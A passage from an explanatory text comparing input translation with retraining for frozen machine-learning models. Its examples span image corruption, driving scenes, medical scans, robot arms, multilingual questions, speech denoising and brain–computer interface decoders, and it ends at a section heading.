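Adding more noise removes more of the corruption, but also more of the evidence of what the image shows. The third step lets DDA add more noise without losing the object, but it also preserves coarse corruption. Fog, for example, changes the brightness and contrast of large areas, so it remains after the image is shrunk, and the adjustment puts it back.

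No single shrink factor suits every corruption. Gao and colleagues varied how far DDA shrinks the images and classified only the translated image. Shrinking by a factor of 2 instead of 8 raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 40.4% to 50.4% on one kind of noise, but lowered it from 41.6% to 22.2% on images with a rubbery distortion.

Averaging the predictions for the corrupted and translated images limits the damage from bad translations. ConvNeXt-B, one of the larger networks, scored 45.6% on the corrupted images, 42.8% on the translated ones and 49.4% with the average. The network must therefore make partly different mistakes on the two versions, so a confident correct answer on one can outweigh an uncertain wrong answer on the other.

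### DDA compared with model updates

Gao and colleagues compared DDA with two methods that update the model: MEMO, which adapts to one image and then resets, and Tent, whose updates accumulate. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet-C at the most severe level of corruption. Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T are newer networks than ResNet-50.

| Method and conditions | ResNet-50 | Swin-T | ConvNeXt-T |
|---|---|---|---|
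| No adaptation | 18.7% | 33.1% | 39.3% |
| MEMO | 24.7% | 29.5% | 37.8% |
| DDA | 29.7% | 40.0% | 44.2% |
| Tent, shuffled batches of 64 | 37.8% | 50.6% | 54.3% |
| Tent, shuffled, one image at a time | 11.4% | 25.6% | 35.6% |
| Tent, batches of 64 sorted by class | 10.4% | 7.6% | 30.5% |
| Tent, shuffled batches of 64, corruptions mixed | 6.5% | 36.9% | 47.4% |

DDA beat MEMO on all three networks. Tent did better than DDA when it received large shuffled batches with one type of corruption at a time. When the corruptions were mixed, Tent beat DDA only on ConvNeXt-T. When it received single images or images sorted by class, it did worse than no adaptation. DDA processes each image separately, so batch size, image order and the mix of corruptions do not affect its results.

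Unlike the original, the version of Tent in this comparison updated almost all of the model's parameters and rewarded varied predictions within each batch. That reward suits shuffled images but is inappropriate when a whole batch shows the same kind of object, which may explain part of the collapse.

DDA's advantage also depends on the type of corruption. On a second benchmark, whose corruptions were chosen to differ from those in ImageNet-C, DDA raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 25.8% to 29.4% but slightly lowered the accuracy of the two newer networks.

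DDA's biggest drawback was its speed. On the same graphics card, it took 13.5 seconds per image, compared with 0.7 for MEMO, so 50,000 images would take nearly eight days with DDA and less than ten hours with MEMO. A faster way of removing the noise reduced DDA's time to 2.4 seconds per image but lowered its accuracy to 27.0%, which was still higher than MEMO's. DDA also has to start again with each image, whereas Tent can reuse what it learned from earlier ones.

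Some later methods combine translation with retraining. Niu and colleagues describe one called SDA, whose developers found that images restored by diffusion still differ slightly from the classifier's training data. SDA therefore fine-tunes the classifier beforehand on synthetic images that resemble the diffusion model's output. *SteeringTTA* (2025) notes that such combinations may improve accuracy more than translation alone.

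### Describing the source in words

DDA needs a diffusion model trained on the source images. *Test-Time Modification* (Jadon, Niemeijer and Asano, 2025) instead uses general image editors, which change a picture according to written instructions. The operator describes the source conditions once, and the editor applies the same description to every new image. For driving scenes, the instruction begins "Transform this scene to bright sunny day with clear dry weather". It also requires the editor to keep every object in place.

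The main tests were in semantic segmentation, where a model labels every pixel as road, car, person and so on. The score for each class is the area where the prediction and the truth overlap, as a percentage of the total area they cover together. A network's score is the average over all classes. The tests used five frozen networks that had been trained on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes in clear weather. The table shows the average score of the five networks with each of two editors.

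| New conditions | No translation | Flux.1 Kontext Max | Qwen-Image-Edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night (Dark Zurich) | 28.6 | 45.0 | 46.3 |
| Night and different places (BDD100K-Night) | 29.7 | 43.1 | 44.3 |
| Bad weather (ACDC) | 50.4 | 58.8 | 61.4 |
| Mainly different places (BDD100K) | 51.8 | 54.2 | 51.7 |

Translation helped greatly with darkness and weather but hardly at all with the mainly geographic shift. This makes sense, because an instruction to change the weather and keep all the objects in place leaves unfamiliar streets as they are. With the Qwen editor, the strongest network's score on the geographic set fell from 58.0 to 55.0.

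These scores also rely on averaging the predictions for the original and translated images. In a separate test on the geographic shift using the Flux editor, the strongest network scored 58.0 without translation, 55.7 with the translated image alone and 58.7 with the average.

The method also improved image classification, raising ResNet-50's accuracy on the artistic renditions in ImageNet-R from 36.1% to 60.8%. The best of several special training methods reached 46.8%. But some of this gain may come from the editor's ability to recognise objects. To turn a sketch of a dog into a realistic photograph, an editor has to represent that the sketch shows a dog, which is most of the classifier's task. The editor's training on large collections of web images also gives it information that ResNet-50 lacks. Jadon and colleagues did not compare their method with test-time adaptation, so these results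 do not show which works better.

The wording of the instruction affects what the editor changes. In one snowy scene, a short handwritten instruction failed to produce the desired change. A longer one, which GPT-5 wrote without detailed guidance, also made the editor remove a car from the road. When the researchers told GPT-5 about the task and asked for an instruction that would preserve the layout, the editor removed the snow and kept the car. Results vary between runs even with a fixed instruction. Over ten runs on Dark Zurich, which has only 50 test images, the networks' scores had standard deviations of 1.2 to 1.6 points.

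Translation times ranged from 90.5 seconds per image, for the Qwen editor on an A100 processor, to 0.4 seconds, for the much smaller Flux.2 Klein 4B on a newer B200. On night scenes, the strongest network scored higher with the small editor (50.9) than with Qwen (47.1). Even with a 0.4-second delay, a car travelling at 50 km/h covers almost six metres before its model receives the translated image.

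### A perfect match with the wrong answers

Both DDA and the image editors try to make a new image look like source data. The faulty sensor that adds 1.5 to every reading shows why this is not enough. Two simple maps bring its readings back to their old distribution:

| Map | Negative parts | Positive parts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| x − 1.5 | N(−1, 1) | N(+1, 1) | 84.1% |
| 1.5 − x | N(+1, 1) | N(−1, 1) | 15.9% |

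Half of the parts are negative and half are positive, so both maps produce exactly the same overall distribution as the original sensor. Matching distributions alone therefore cannot show which map is right, however many unlabelled readings are available. The second map swaps the classes, so the frozen model misclassifies almost every part.

If the class frequencies change, matching can even favour the wrong map. Suppose 80% of parts were positive in the training data but only 20% are now. The wrong map, which swaps the classes, centres 80% of the readings on +1, as in training. The correct map centres only 20% there, so it appears to match worse.

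An engineer can rule out the swap by labelling a few parts or by preferring the map that changes the readings least. With equally common classes, the average squared change is 2.25 for x − 1.5 and 10.25 for 1.5 − x. DDA's comparison of coarse structure similarly keeps the translated image close to the original. Preferring small changes fails, however, when the correct translation requires a large one.

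Requiring the translation to be reversible does not rule out the swap. CycleGAN trains one translator in each direction and penalises them if an image does not return to its original form after passing through both. But applying 1.5 − x twice returns the original reading exactly, so the swap incurs no penalty.

### Adding and removing signs of disease

In medical images, the same weakness can change a diagnosis. Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018), in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, trained CycleGAN to convert one type of brain MRI scan into another. Half of the input scans showed tumours. The researchers varied the proportion of scans with tumours among the real scans that the output had to resemble. The translator removed tumours from patients' images when none of those real scans had tumours, and added tumours to healthy brains when all of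 them did. Between these extremes, a separate classifier found tumours in more of the translated images as the proportion rose.

The extreme cases were deliberately exaggerated, and the classifier was only 80% accurate, but a milder version could easily arise. If a hospital's cancer clinic uses a model trained mostly on healthy people at a screening centre, a translator trained to match the old distribution can match it more closely by making the new patients look healthier.

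Cohen and colleagues also trained a translator on pairs of scans showing the same brain in both forms, and penalised it for each pixel that differed from the real result. This caused the least bias, but the translator still failed on tumours if its training pairs contained none, so they concluded that such a system could not properly translate a new disease. *Data synthesis and adversarial networks* (2021), a review of cancer imaging, suggests adding a penalty for errors in regions that experts have marked, such as tumours, though the experts must then know in advance what to preserve.

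Stain normalisation can cause similar problems. In Lin and colleagues' study, CycleGAN made the nuclei in one batch look larger and more irregular, which pathologists can read as a sign of aggressive cancer. Jabar and colleagues found that a diffusion-based method added texture to areas that should have stayed blank. SemaNorm counters such changes by penalising differences in the pattern of nuclei. Without this penalty, the proportion of nuclei that could be matched before and after translation fell from 94% to 87%, and the classifier's accuracy fell from 91.6% to 89.2%.

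Matching distributions inside the model can also do harm. *Do Center Biases Propagate?* (2026) tested ComBat, which removes differences between hospitals in the average and spread of a model's internal features. The paper's combined score for accuracy and robustness fell in 34 of 48 cases. The paper suggests this may be because the correction also removes information the model needs for diagnosis.

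### Monitoring both images

A successful translation makes an unusual input look ordinary, so a monitor that checks only the translated version can fail to detect a problem. Suppose the sorting machine subtracts the average from each batch of readings and a control chart then checks the result. The chart will always show an average of 0, so it will raise no alarm if positive parts become more common and the subtraction makes the machine less accurate. Similarly, an image translator could replace an unfamiliar obstacle with a familiar stretch of road.

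Gao and colleagues point out that a person can look at a translated image and notice a missing car, whereas a change to millions of parameters is much harder to interpret. In one of their examples, the diffusion model added details to a clean photograph of a peacock. They also say that automatic checks of translated images need more research.

A monitor should therefore receive the original image as well as the translated one. It can check the original for anything unfamiliar, compare the two versions for missing or added objects, and raise an alarm when the model's predictions for them disagree. Averaging the predictions instead can hide the disagreement. If a model gives a 60% probability of a tumour for the original scan and 2% for the translated one, the average is 31% and the system reports no tumour, even though the disagreement is a good reason to ask a doctor.

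These checks solve only part of the problem. Every night image is unfamiliar to a monitor trained on daytime scenes, so an alarm about the original could be caused by a strange object or by ordinary darkness. The predictions can also agree and both be wrong. If a pedestrian is too dark for the model to detect in the original and the editor leaves them out of the daytime version, the model will report an empty road both times.

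## Translating text, speech and robot camera views

An image editor that turns night into day has to estimate how the scene would look in daylight. When engineers replace one robot arm with another, they can calculate most of the translation between the arms' camera images, because they know both arms' shapes, their joint angles and the camera's position. Text and speech have no comparable geometry, so their translators have to learn from examples.

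### Painting one robot over another

Chen, Hari and colleagues (2024), in *Mirage*, trained policies on one robot arm, the Franka, and used them to control another, the UR5, without collecting any data on the UR5. For each decision, Mirage works as follows:

1. A renderer calculates from the UR5's joint angles which pixels show the UR5. The system removes those pixels and fills the gap using the colours around it.
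2. The system works out which joint angles would put the Franka's gripper where the UR5's gripper is, and draws the Franka in that position.
3. The frozen policy receives the edited image and chooses a movement for the Franka.
4. A model of the Franka's motion predicts where its gripper would end up. The system converts this pose (position and orientation) into the UR5's coordinates and moves the UR5's gripper there.

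In symbols, the UR5's next pose is

T f(p, π(p, o′)),

where o′ is the edited image, p is the gripper's current pose in the Franka's coordinates, π is the policy, f is the motion model, and T converts the result into the UR5's coordinates. Mirage therefore translates the policy's output as well as its input.

The table shows success rates on real robots. In the drawer and cup tasks, the gripper changed as well as the arm.

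| Task | Franka | UR5, no translation | UR5, coordinates converted | UR5, Mirage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a toy tiger in a bowl | 90% | 0% | 50% | 90% |
| Open a drawer | 80% | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Stack cups | 80% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Put a pepper in a toaster and close the door | 60% | 0% | 0% | 30% |

Painting the image without converting the coordinates gave 0% success on all four tasks, so the policy needed both. The geometry also has to be accurate. On the tiger task, success fell to 80% when the painted arm was about 10 pixels out of place and to 50% at about 30 pixels. A 5 cm error in the gripper's reported height reduced success to 20%.

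### When the new body moves differently

Painting corrects only the robot's appearance. Two arms can also respond differently to the same command, and Chen and colleagues measured the effect in simulations that did not use images. They mounted the Franka's gripper on a UR5e, a newer version of the UR5. When the UR5e moved to the pose that the Franka would have reached, it stacked blocks 96% of the time and fitted a square part on a peg 74% of the time. When it carried out the Franka's commands unchanged, these rates fell to 36% and 10%.

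The new arm finishes each movement before it starts the next so that it reaches each pose accurately. Mirage therefore suits slow tasks in which objects stay put between movements, and would work poorly for fast ones such as catching a ball.

Accurate poses do not help if the new hand needs a different grasp. An arm called the Jaco succeeded on the peg task 21% of the time with the Franka's gripper, but only 1% of the time with its own three-fingered gripper. The policy's plan is for a two-fingered grasp, and no change to the image can produce a plan for a three-fingered one.

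### Editing the training images

Filling in the background behind a removed arm leaves blurred patches. *SHADOW* (Lepert, Doshi and Bohg, 2025) avoids this by editing the training images too. It blacks out the original arm in each one and adds a black silhouette of the new arm, with its gripper in the same pose as the original's. When the policy runs on the new arm, *SHADOW* blacks out that arm and adds the silhouette of the original. The policy therefore receives the same combined black shape in training and in use.

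The second outline is essential for transfer to another arm. On a simulated stacking task, a policy trained with only the original arm blacked out succeeded 94% of the time on that arm and 2% on a UR5e. A policy trained with both outlines succeeded 98% of the time on the original arm and 97% on the UR5e. Removing the arm's colour and texture did no measurable harm in the paper's tests, even on the original robot.

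On real robots, Shadow's average success rate was more than twice Mirage's. However, Shadow needs a new policy for every new robot, trained on the old recordings, whereas Mirage works with an existing policy. Shadow is also sensitive to camera calibration. Random calibration errors of around 1 cm and 5° cut its success rate from 98% to 64% when the robot was placing a mug in a container, and from 76% to 16% with a wider, hexagonal object.

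Later methods paint only the training images. *RoVi-Aug* (2024) introduced this partly to avoid Mirage's need for a fast renderer and accurate calibration during use. Bajamahal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MonoDuo*, recorded a person and a one-armed robot doing two-handed tasks together. They then painted a robot arm over each of them and trained a policy for a two-armed robot on the result. Without any recordings of the two-armed robot, the policy succeeded 35–70% of the time, depending on the task. They also fine-tuned it on 25 real demonstrations per task and compared it with a policy trained on those 25 alone:

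| Task | 25 demonstrations alone | Painted data, then 25 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Lift a box | 30% | 100% |
| Pack a backpack | 25% | 90% |
| Zip a jacket | 5% | 75% |

The painting is much the same as Mirage's, but here the edited recordings are used to retrain the model. Editing took about 106 seconds per recording, or six hours on a single processor for the 200 recordings of one task. After retraining, the robot runs without a translator, while Mirage has to edit images for as long as the robot is in use. *OXE-AugE* (2025) extends the approach to large existing datasets, including recordings with no exact camera calibration.

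### Translating questions into English

For text, the equivalent of Mirage is to translate a question into a language the model handles well, which researchers call "translate-test". *Language Ideologies in a Multilingual Society* (2026) explains that the translation will contain errors, but the model may gain more from the familiar language than it loses to them. English is the usual choice. According to *Choosing the Right Language Mode at Inference Time for Multilingual Reliability* (2026), models' internal representations often have an English-centred structure even when the text is in another language.

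*Learning When to Translate for Multilingual Reasoning* (Kang and Kim, 2026) uses Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, to compare translation with training. The table shows the model's accuracy on the easiest level of a mathematics benchmark. The fourth column gives, for each language, the best result from three training methods that use no translator in deployment.

| Language | Original question | Translated into English | Trained, no translator | Model chooses |
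|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 95.7% | 95.7% | 95.7% | 95.7% |
| Korean | 89.6% | 90.9% | 89.3% | 86.7% |
| Arabic | 89.3% | 91.2% | 88.0% | 89.6% |
| Telugu | 66.7% | 81.9% | 65.6% | 68.0% |
| Swahili | 32.5% | 84.8% | 39.2% | 89.6% |
| Yoruba | 8.5% | 78.4% | 11.2% | 56.3% |
| Zulu | 8.0% | 88.5% | 6.7% | 87.2% |

Translation helped greatly in Swahili, Yoruba and Zulu, but barely at all in Korean or Arabic, which the model already understood well. Training barely helped, but the test put it at a disadvantage. The training problems were in Arabic, Thai and Swahili, so the rows for other languages measure whether training in one language carries over to another. The training was also brief and covered only mathematics, so the results do not show how much training on billions of words of Swahili would help.

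Translation could not make up for a lack of mathematical skill. It raised average accuracy across the ten languages tested from 64.4% to 88.6% on the easiest problems, but only from 19.8% to 24.2% on the hardest. Translating every question raised the cost per question from $0.0019 to $0.0039. The translator was GPT-4.1, a much more capable model than the one answering the questions.

For the last column, Kang and Kim trained the model to request a translation only when it was likely to help. During training, they counted a translation as useful if it raised the model's accuracy on a question by at least 50 percentage points, measured over four attempts with it and four without. The trained model requested translations for about a fifth of the questions. It cost 7% less than the original model with no translator, because its reasoning also became shorter. It was weakest in Yoruba, where it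 requested a translation for only 61% of the questions that the original model could reliably solve in English but not in Yoruba.

### When the original text works better

Translation can also make a model less accurate. *When Language Shapes Thought* (2025) tested models on factual questions. GPT and Gemini models did better with the original question than with its English translation in every language tested. Llama and Mistral models did too, except in Arabic. The paper suggests that models did well in English in earlier studies because people have documented general knowledge more extensively in English. If so, a model may answer a question about a Korean village better in Korean, even when it reasons better in English.

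Whether translation helps also depends on the form of the answer. *Cross-Lingual Transfer for Low-Resource Natural Language Processing* (2025) tested a task that required labelling particular words in a text. XLM-R large, a multilingual model, did better when it worked on the original language than when the researchers translated either the test data or the training data. After translating, they also had to match words between the two versions to transfer the labels, which added a second source of error.

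### Rewriting unfamiliar text

A text classifier trained on newspaper film reviews may struggle with a post full of slang. In *Improving Black-box Robustness with In-Context Rewriting*, O'Brien, Ng and colleagues (2024) had a language model rewrite each new text several times, ran a frozen classifier on the rewrites, and combined its predictions. In one version, the prompt included examples of the kind of text the classifier was trained on, for the language model to imitate. *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) also tested this version.

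Rewriting unfamiliar text raised the accuracy of BERT, an older language model used here as a classifier, by an average of 4.48 percentage points. It did not lower BERT's average accuracy on familiar text. Rewriting only the texts the classifier was uncertain about kept these gains with 58% fewer rewrites, but it doesn't correct mistakes on texts where the classifier is confident.

*Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* (Gupta, Blum and colleagues, 2023) used a similar method against attackers who alter a text to fool a classifier. On film reviews, its rewriter raised accuracy under attack by more than 4% over the best earlier defence. It lowered accuracy on unaltered text by 0.5%, while that defence lowered it by 2.5%.

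Both studies used classifiers much weaker than today's language models. A developer who can use a large model to rewrite every text can usually use the same model to classify the texts instead. Rewriting makes most sense when the developer has to keep the old classifier, for example because other software depends on its exact categories.

### Cleaning speech before recognition

Removing noise from a recording often helped speech recognisers trained on clean speech. Modern recognisers are trained on much messier data. OpenAI trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of varied recordings, many of them noisy, so a noisy recording may already resemble its training data.

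*When De-noising Hurts* (Chondhekar, Murukuri and colleagues, 2025) tested one widely used noise remover with four speech recognisers on 500 mock medical consultations, using the original recordings and nine versions with added noise. Noise removal increased errors in all 40 combinations of recogniser and condition. The table gives word error rates, which count wrong, missing and extra words as a percentage of the words spoken.

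| Recogniser and noise | Noisy | Cleaned |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper, loud background noise | 8.8% | 25.8% |
| Parrotlet-a (a medical recogniser), loud background noise | 4.2% | 9.2% |
| Whisper, strong hiss | 16.2% | 51.1% |
| Gemini Flash 2.0, strong hiss | 11.2% | 57.8% |

The researchers offer two explanations. The noise remover may delete sounds that the recogniser could have used. The consonant "s" is itself a hiss, for example, so suppressing hiss might turn "cats" into "cat", even when a robust recogniser might have picked out the faint "s" from the noise. The noise remover may also cause a new distribution shift by adding distortions that people hardly notice but that are absent from the recogniser's training data.

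A recording can therefore be closer to clean speech but harder to recognise. *When Audio Separation Hurts Zero-Shot ASR* (Islam, Nahar and Hamid, 2026) tested SAM-Audio, a general model for separating sounds, on noisy English recordings. SAM-Audio brought 72% of the recordings closer to the clean originals, as measured by the signal-to-noise ratio, but the error rate of a small version of Whisper rose from 10.5% to 21.7% on the cleaned recordings. Some larger versions had error rates above 100% even before cleaning, so their results are hard to interpret.

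Noise removal still helps in some cases. In *Training-Free Intelligibility-Guided Observation Addition for Noisy ASR*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a noise remover and tested it with several speech recognisers on two sets of recordings. One set resembled the noise remover's training data, and the other came from real buses, cafes and streets.

| Recogniser | Test recordings | Noisy | Cleaned | Blended |
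|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper | Similar to the noise remover's training data | 3.12% | 2.34% | 2.24% |
| Wav2Vec2 | Similar to the noise remover's training data | 11.39% | 8.09% | 7.61% |
| Whisper | Buses, cafes and streets | 6.48% | 15.75% | 5.86% |
| Wav2Vec2 | Buses, cafes and streets | 42.24% | 30.91% | 24.03% |

Wav2Vec2, which is more sensitive to noise, benefited in both settings, but Whisper benefited only when the noise remover was working on familiar data. A learned translator such as the noise remover can itself fail under distribution shift.

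For the last column, the researchers mixed the two recordings:

blend = s × noisy + (1 − s) × cleaned.

The weight s is the recogniser's confidence on the noisy recording divided by the sum of its confidences on both recordings. Blending gave fewer errors than either recording alone in all four rows. It puts back some of the deleted sound and dilutes the distortions, so we can't tell from its success which of the two explanations matters more. With a weaker noise remover, blending sometimes did slightly worse than using the noisy recording unchanged.

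Even well-designed noise removal helps strong speech recognisers less than weak ones. In *Parallel Time-Band Mixing with Learned Observation-Adding for Robust ASR Front-Ends*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) also blend the original audio back into the cleaned version. On real noisy recordings, their system cut the smallest Whisper model's error rate from 35.0% to 26.1%, but the largest model's only from 6.7% to 6.2%.

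### Removing a second voice

A speech recogniser that handles noise well may still transcribe the wrong person. *The Voice on the Line* (Zolkepli, 2026) reports that NVIDIA's Parakeet recogniser had an error rate of 23.2% on recordings with a second voice, almost entirely because it included other people's words. VoxLock, a filter that keeps only the main speaker, reduced this to 5.0%. With Zolkepli's own filter, the error rate averaged 14.8% over nine test sets, compared with 46.8% for unfiltered recordings.

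These filters succeed where ordinary noise removal fails because they use a sample of the caller's voice, which the recogniser does not. Zolkepli's filter uses the loudest three seconds of the call so far as its sample, on the assumption that the caller is the loudest speaker.

The filter can still damage the caller's own speech. On clean calls with only one speaker, it changed 5.6% of the words in the transcript. In tests with a voice assistant and background noise, it cut false interruptions of the assistant from 2.77 to 1.05 per minute, but raised Whisper's error rate on the caller's speech from 7.4% to 13.4%. An operator might accept the extra errors for the sake of smoother conversation, but probably not if the transcript has to serve as an accurate medical record.

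### Adding facts to the model's context

Translation makes an input familiar but gives the model no new facts. Suppose a company changed its leave rule last week, and an employee asks in Romanian how much leave it allows. Translating the question into English may help the model interpret it, but the model will still give the old answer. Adding the new rule to the model's context, the text supplied along with the question, can correct this without retraining.

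Unlike a translation, a document can add information that the input lacks, so context can help even with concept shift, such as the change in the leave rule. Similarly, if the name of a soft drink depends on the region, adding the customer's region to the input would let the model use the right name.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026) helps separate the two effects. The researchers gave each model the correct evidence along with the claim, then compared the model's accuracy in the original language and in an English translation.

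| Model | Romanian | Romanian translated into English | Greek | Greek translated into English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 17.9% | 50.5% | 24.7% | 64.2% |
| Qwen | 34.2% | 42.6% | 46.8% | 51.1% |

The models had the evidence in every case, so missing facts cannot explain the gains from translation. Llama scored 80% on claims originally in English, and the paper attributes part of the remaining gap to context lost in translation. A system may therefore need both a document that contains the answer and a translation that lets the model use it.

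### How software engineers keep old programs running

Programmers face a similar choice when an old program has to run on a new system. They can rewrite or recompile the program, which resembles retraining, or leave it unchanged and put other software between it and the new system. An adapter converts data or commands between two interfaces. A compatibility layer takes the old program's requests and carries them out using the new system's functions. An emulator imitates the old machine.

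In 2020 Apple began replacing the Intel processors in its Macs with its own chips, which use different instructions. Apple's Rosetta 2 software converts programs written for Intel processors so that they run on the new chips. It does much of this work and saves the result before a program first runs, much as MonoDuo edits its recordings in advance. Some programs generate new instructions while running, and Rosetta has to convert those as they appear. Apple warned that converted programs might start or run more slowly.

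Rosetta also does not convert kernel extensions, which work inside the operating system, or programs that simulate a whole Intel computer. Early versions did not support some Intel instructions used for fast calculation. A program and its plug-ins must use the same kind of instructions, so a user who needs one old plug-in may have to run an entire up-to-date program through Rosetta.

A translator needs upkeep for as long as anyone relies on the old programs. For each new version of macOS, Apple has had to maintain both Rosetta and the Intel versions of the system functions those programs call. In 2025 it announced that full support would last only through macOS 27, after which it would keep a smaller part for some older games. Developers who had already recompiled their programs for the new chips didn't need to change anything.

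Translators for learned models need similar upkeep. Mirage needs an accurate model of each new arm and a new calibration whenever somebody moves the camera. If engineers add another translator after every change, errors can accumulate. If five translators run in sequence and each independently preserves the right answer 98% of the time, the whole sequence preserves it about 90% of the time. Apple's engineers could consult a specification of what each Intel instruction does, but a neural network has no such specification for its inputs, so engineers have to test a translator on examples to find out whether it works.

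## Translation and retraining compared in brain–computer interfaces

This upkeep problem is acute in brain–computer interfaces because their inputs change from day to day. An intracortical interface records the activity of neurons through tiny electrodes in the brain. A model called a decoder turns the recordings into an output such as cursor movement, so a person with paralysis can use a computer. When the recordings change, engineers can either translate them for the old decoder or retrain the decoder. Researchers have compared the two approaches on the same person.

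### How the recordings drift

*Long-term unsupervised recalibration of cursor-based intracortical brain–computer interfaces* (Wilson, Stein and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed comparison. Its main participant, T5, was a 69-year-old man with a spinal cord injury and two 96-electrode grids in his motor cortex. He moved a cursor by trying to move his hand as if it held a joystick. Every 20 milliseconds, a linear decoder converted the firing rates on the 192 channels into a cursor velocity.

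To train such a decoder, researchers ask the user to aim at targets on a screen. The label at each moment is the direction from the cursor to the target. Retraining in this way interrupts normal use and often requires a technician, according to *Test-Time Adaptation of Spiking Neural Networks for Intracortical Neural Decoding* (2026). The paper lists several causes of drift in the recordings, including small electrode movements and tissue growth around the electrodes.

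A channel's firing rate x depends on the direction θ in which the user is aiming, roughly as

x = b + a cos(θ − θ_p),

where b is the channel's average rate, a is the strength of its response, and θ_p is its preferred direction. Suppose b is 20 spikes per second, a is 10, and the preferred direction is right. The channel fires at 30 when the user aims right, 20 when they aim up and 10 when they aim left. If b rises to 25, subtracting 5 from each reading corrects the change. But if the preferred direction turns from right to up, the channel fires at 30 when the user aims up, and the old decoder takes this as evidence of a movement to the right. No offset can correct that.

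Wilson and colleagues give an example of each change. They measure accuracy by R², the share of the variation in the intended movement that the decoder predicts. R² is negative if the decoder does worse than always predicting the average. In one pair of sessions, correcting the offsets raised R² from −0.21 to 0.23. In another, where the preferred directions had changed greatly, the old decoder scored −0.016 even with corrected offsets, while a retrained decoder scored 0.53.

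Both changes happened quickly in T5. After one to two weeks, an old decoder typically added a false velocity 79% as large as its response to his strongest effort, which made control almost impossible. The angle between the weights of decoders fitted to different recordings, which measures how far the preferred directions have changed, was 41° for recordings from the same session and 71° for recordings one to two weeks apart.

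### Aligning new recordings with the first day

Neurons fire in coordinated patterns, so a few numbers can summarise most of the activity on all 192 channels. Degenhart, Bishop and colleagues (2020), in *Stabilization of a brain-computer interface via the alignment of low-dimensional spaces*, used this to build a translator. It works as follows:

1. On the first day, factor analysis finds a small set of shared patterns, called factors, and a matrix L₀ that records how strongly each channel reflects each factor. Engineers train a decoder on the factors and freeze it.
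2. On a later day, factor analysis of the new, unlabelled recordings gives another matrix, L₁.
3. The method selects the channels that seem to have changed least and finds the rotation O that brings L₁O closest to L₀ on those channels.
4. It rotates the new factors in the same way and passes them to the frozen decoder.

In tests with monkeys, this restored good cursor control after severe and abrupt changes in the recordings, and it could outperform retraining with labels.

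Finding the correct rotation depends on having enough stable channels, and fewer remain as the drift continues. If a user aims equally often in every direction, the activity forms a roughly circular pattern that looks much the same after a quarter turn. A rotation that is off by a quarter turn would therefore match the first day's distribution but send the cursor sideways whenever the user aimed up. An image translator can swap classes for the same reason.

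Adversarial networks can correct changes more complicated than a rotation. A generator network alters the new recordings, and a discriminator network learns to distinguish the altered recordings from those made on the first day. Training continues until the discriminator can no longer easily tell the two apart. In ADAN, the discriminator compresses and reconstructs the recordings, and the method compares the reconstruction errors. Cycle-GAN, adapted from the image translator of the same name, compares the full recordings directly and again requires the translation to be reversible.

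### Alignment in monkeys

Ma, Rizzoglio and colleagues (2023), in *Using adversarial networks to extend brain computer interface decoding accuracy over time*, compared the three kinds of alignment on recordings from six monkeys doing five tasks. Each of the seven datasets covered about 30 to 100 days. They trained a decoder on one day, froze it, and measured how far its R² fell below that of a decoder retrained every day with labels. The table gives this drop in R² after one day.

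| Method | Separate trials, all monkeys | Continuous recording, one monkey | Time to fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle-GAN | 0.02 | 0.05 | 98 seconds |
| ADAN | 0.06 | 0.14 | 129 seconds |
| Rotation | 0.11 | 0.18 | 11.5 seconds |

Decoders tested on the day they were trained had an R² of about 0.72, so Cycle-GAN lost very little overnight. The losses grew over the following weeks with all three methods. Cycle-GAN needed little data. In the longest dataset, its R² fell by an average of 0.10 when it was fitted to only 20 attempts at the task, compared with 0.20 for rotation fitted to 120 attempts.

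The networks could also fill in missing channels. One electrode recorded activity on the first day but not on day 95, and both networks generated suitable activity for it. They must have derived that activity from the remaining channels, so it put the input into the form the decoder needed but added no information about the monkey's intentions.

Ma and colleagues suggest that some of the remaining loss came from the monkeys changing how they did the task. An animal can reach the same position with a different posture and different muscles. Alignment cannot correct for this if the new movements lie outside the range the decoder learned.

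A later method, NoMAD, also uses the way neural activity changes over time. *Stabilizing brain-computer interfaces through alignment of latent dynamics* (Karpowicz, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports that NoMAD's accuracy did not noticeably decline over three months in one monkey, and that it did much better than rotation or ADAN. However, Ma and colleagues, commenting on an earlier version of the paper, note that NoMAD was already more accurate on the first day, before any alignment. Much of its advantage may therefore come from better processing of noisy recordings.

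These studies tested the decoder on saved recordings, so the monkeys could not react to its mistakes. This turned out to matter in the comparison with retraining.

### Retraining on inferred targets

Wilson and colleagues' own method, PRI-T, retrains the decoder on pseudo-labels. It uses the fact that people usually move a cursor towards something. PRI-T divides the screen into a 20 × 20 grid and treats each of the 400 squares as a possible target. It then works as follows:

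1. A hidden Markov model, which infers a sequence of unseen states from noisy observations, assumes that the target stays in the same square from one 20-millisecond step to the next with probability 0.999.
2. The model also assumes that the cursor usually moves roughly towards the target. It allows for more variation near the target, where a small change in position greatly changes the direction.
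3. An algorithm finds the sequence of targets that best explains the whole path of the cursor.
4. The direction from the cursor to the inferred target becomes the pseudo-label for the brain activity at that moment.

The new decoder D minimises

Σ wₜ‖ŷₜ − Dxₜ‖²,

where xₜ is the brain activity at time t, ŷₜ is the pseudo-label, and wₜ is the square of the probability that the model gives to its most likely target. Uncertain moments therefore count for less. An older method, RTI, instead assumes that the target was wherever the user made a selection, and relabels the movement just before it.

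To compare PRI-T with alignment, the researchers first used T5's recordings from 73 sessions over five years. They trained a decoder on one session, adapted it to a later one without labels, and measured its accuracy as a share of what retraining with labels achieved. Correcting only the offsets gave a median of 78% over 239 pairs of sessions. Rotation, ADAN and PRI-T all scored between 89% and 91%, and averaging the outputs of PRI-T and rotation gave 96%.

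These were pairs in which correcting the offsets already worked fairly well. When the preferred directions had changed greatly, every method failed. The researchers therefore tried dividing a long drift into daily steps.

### Sixty simulated days

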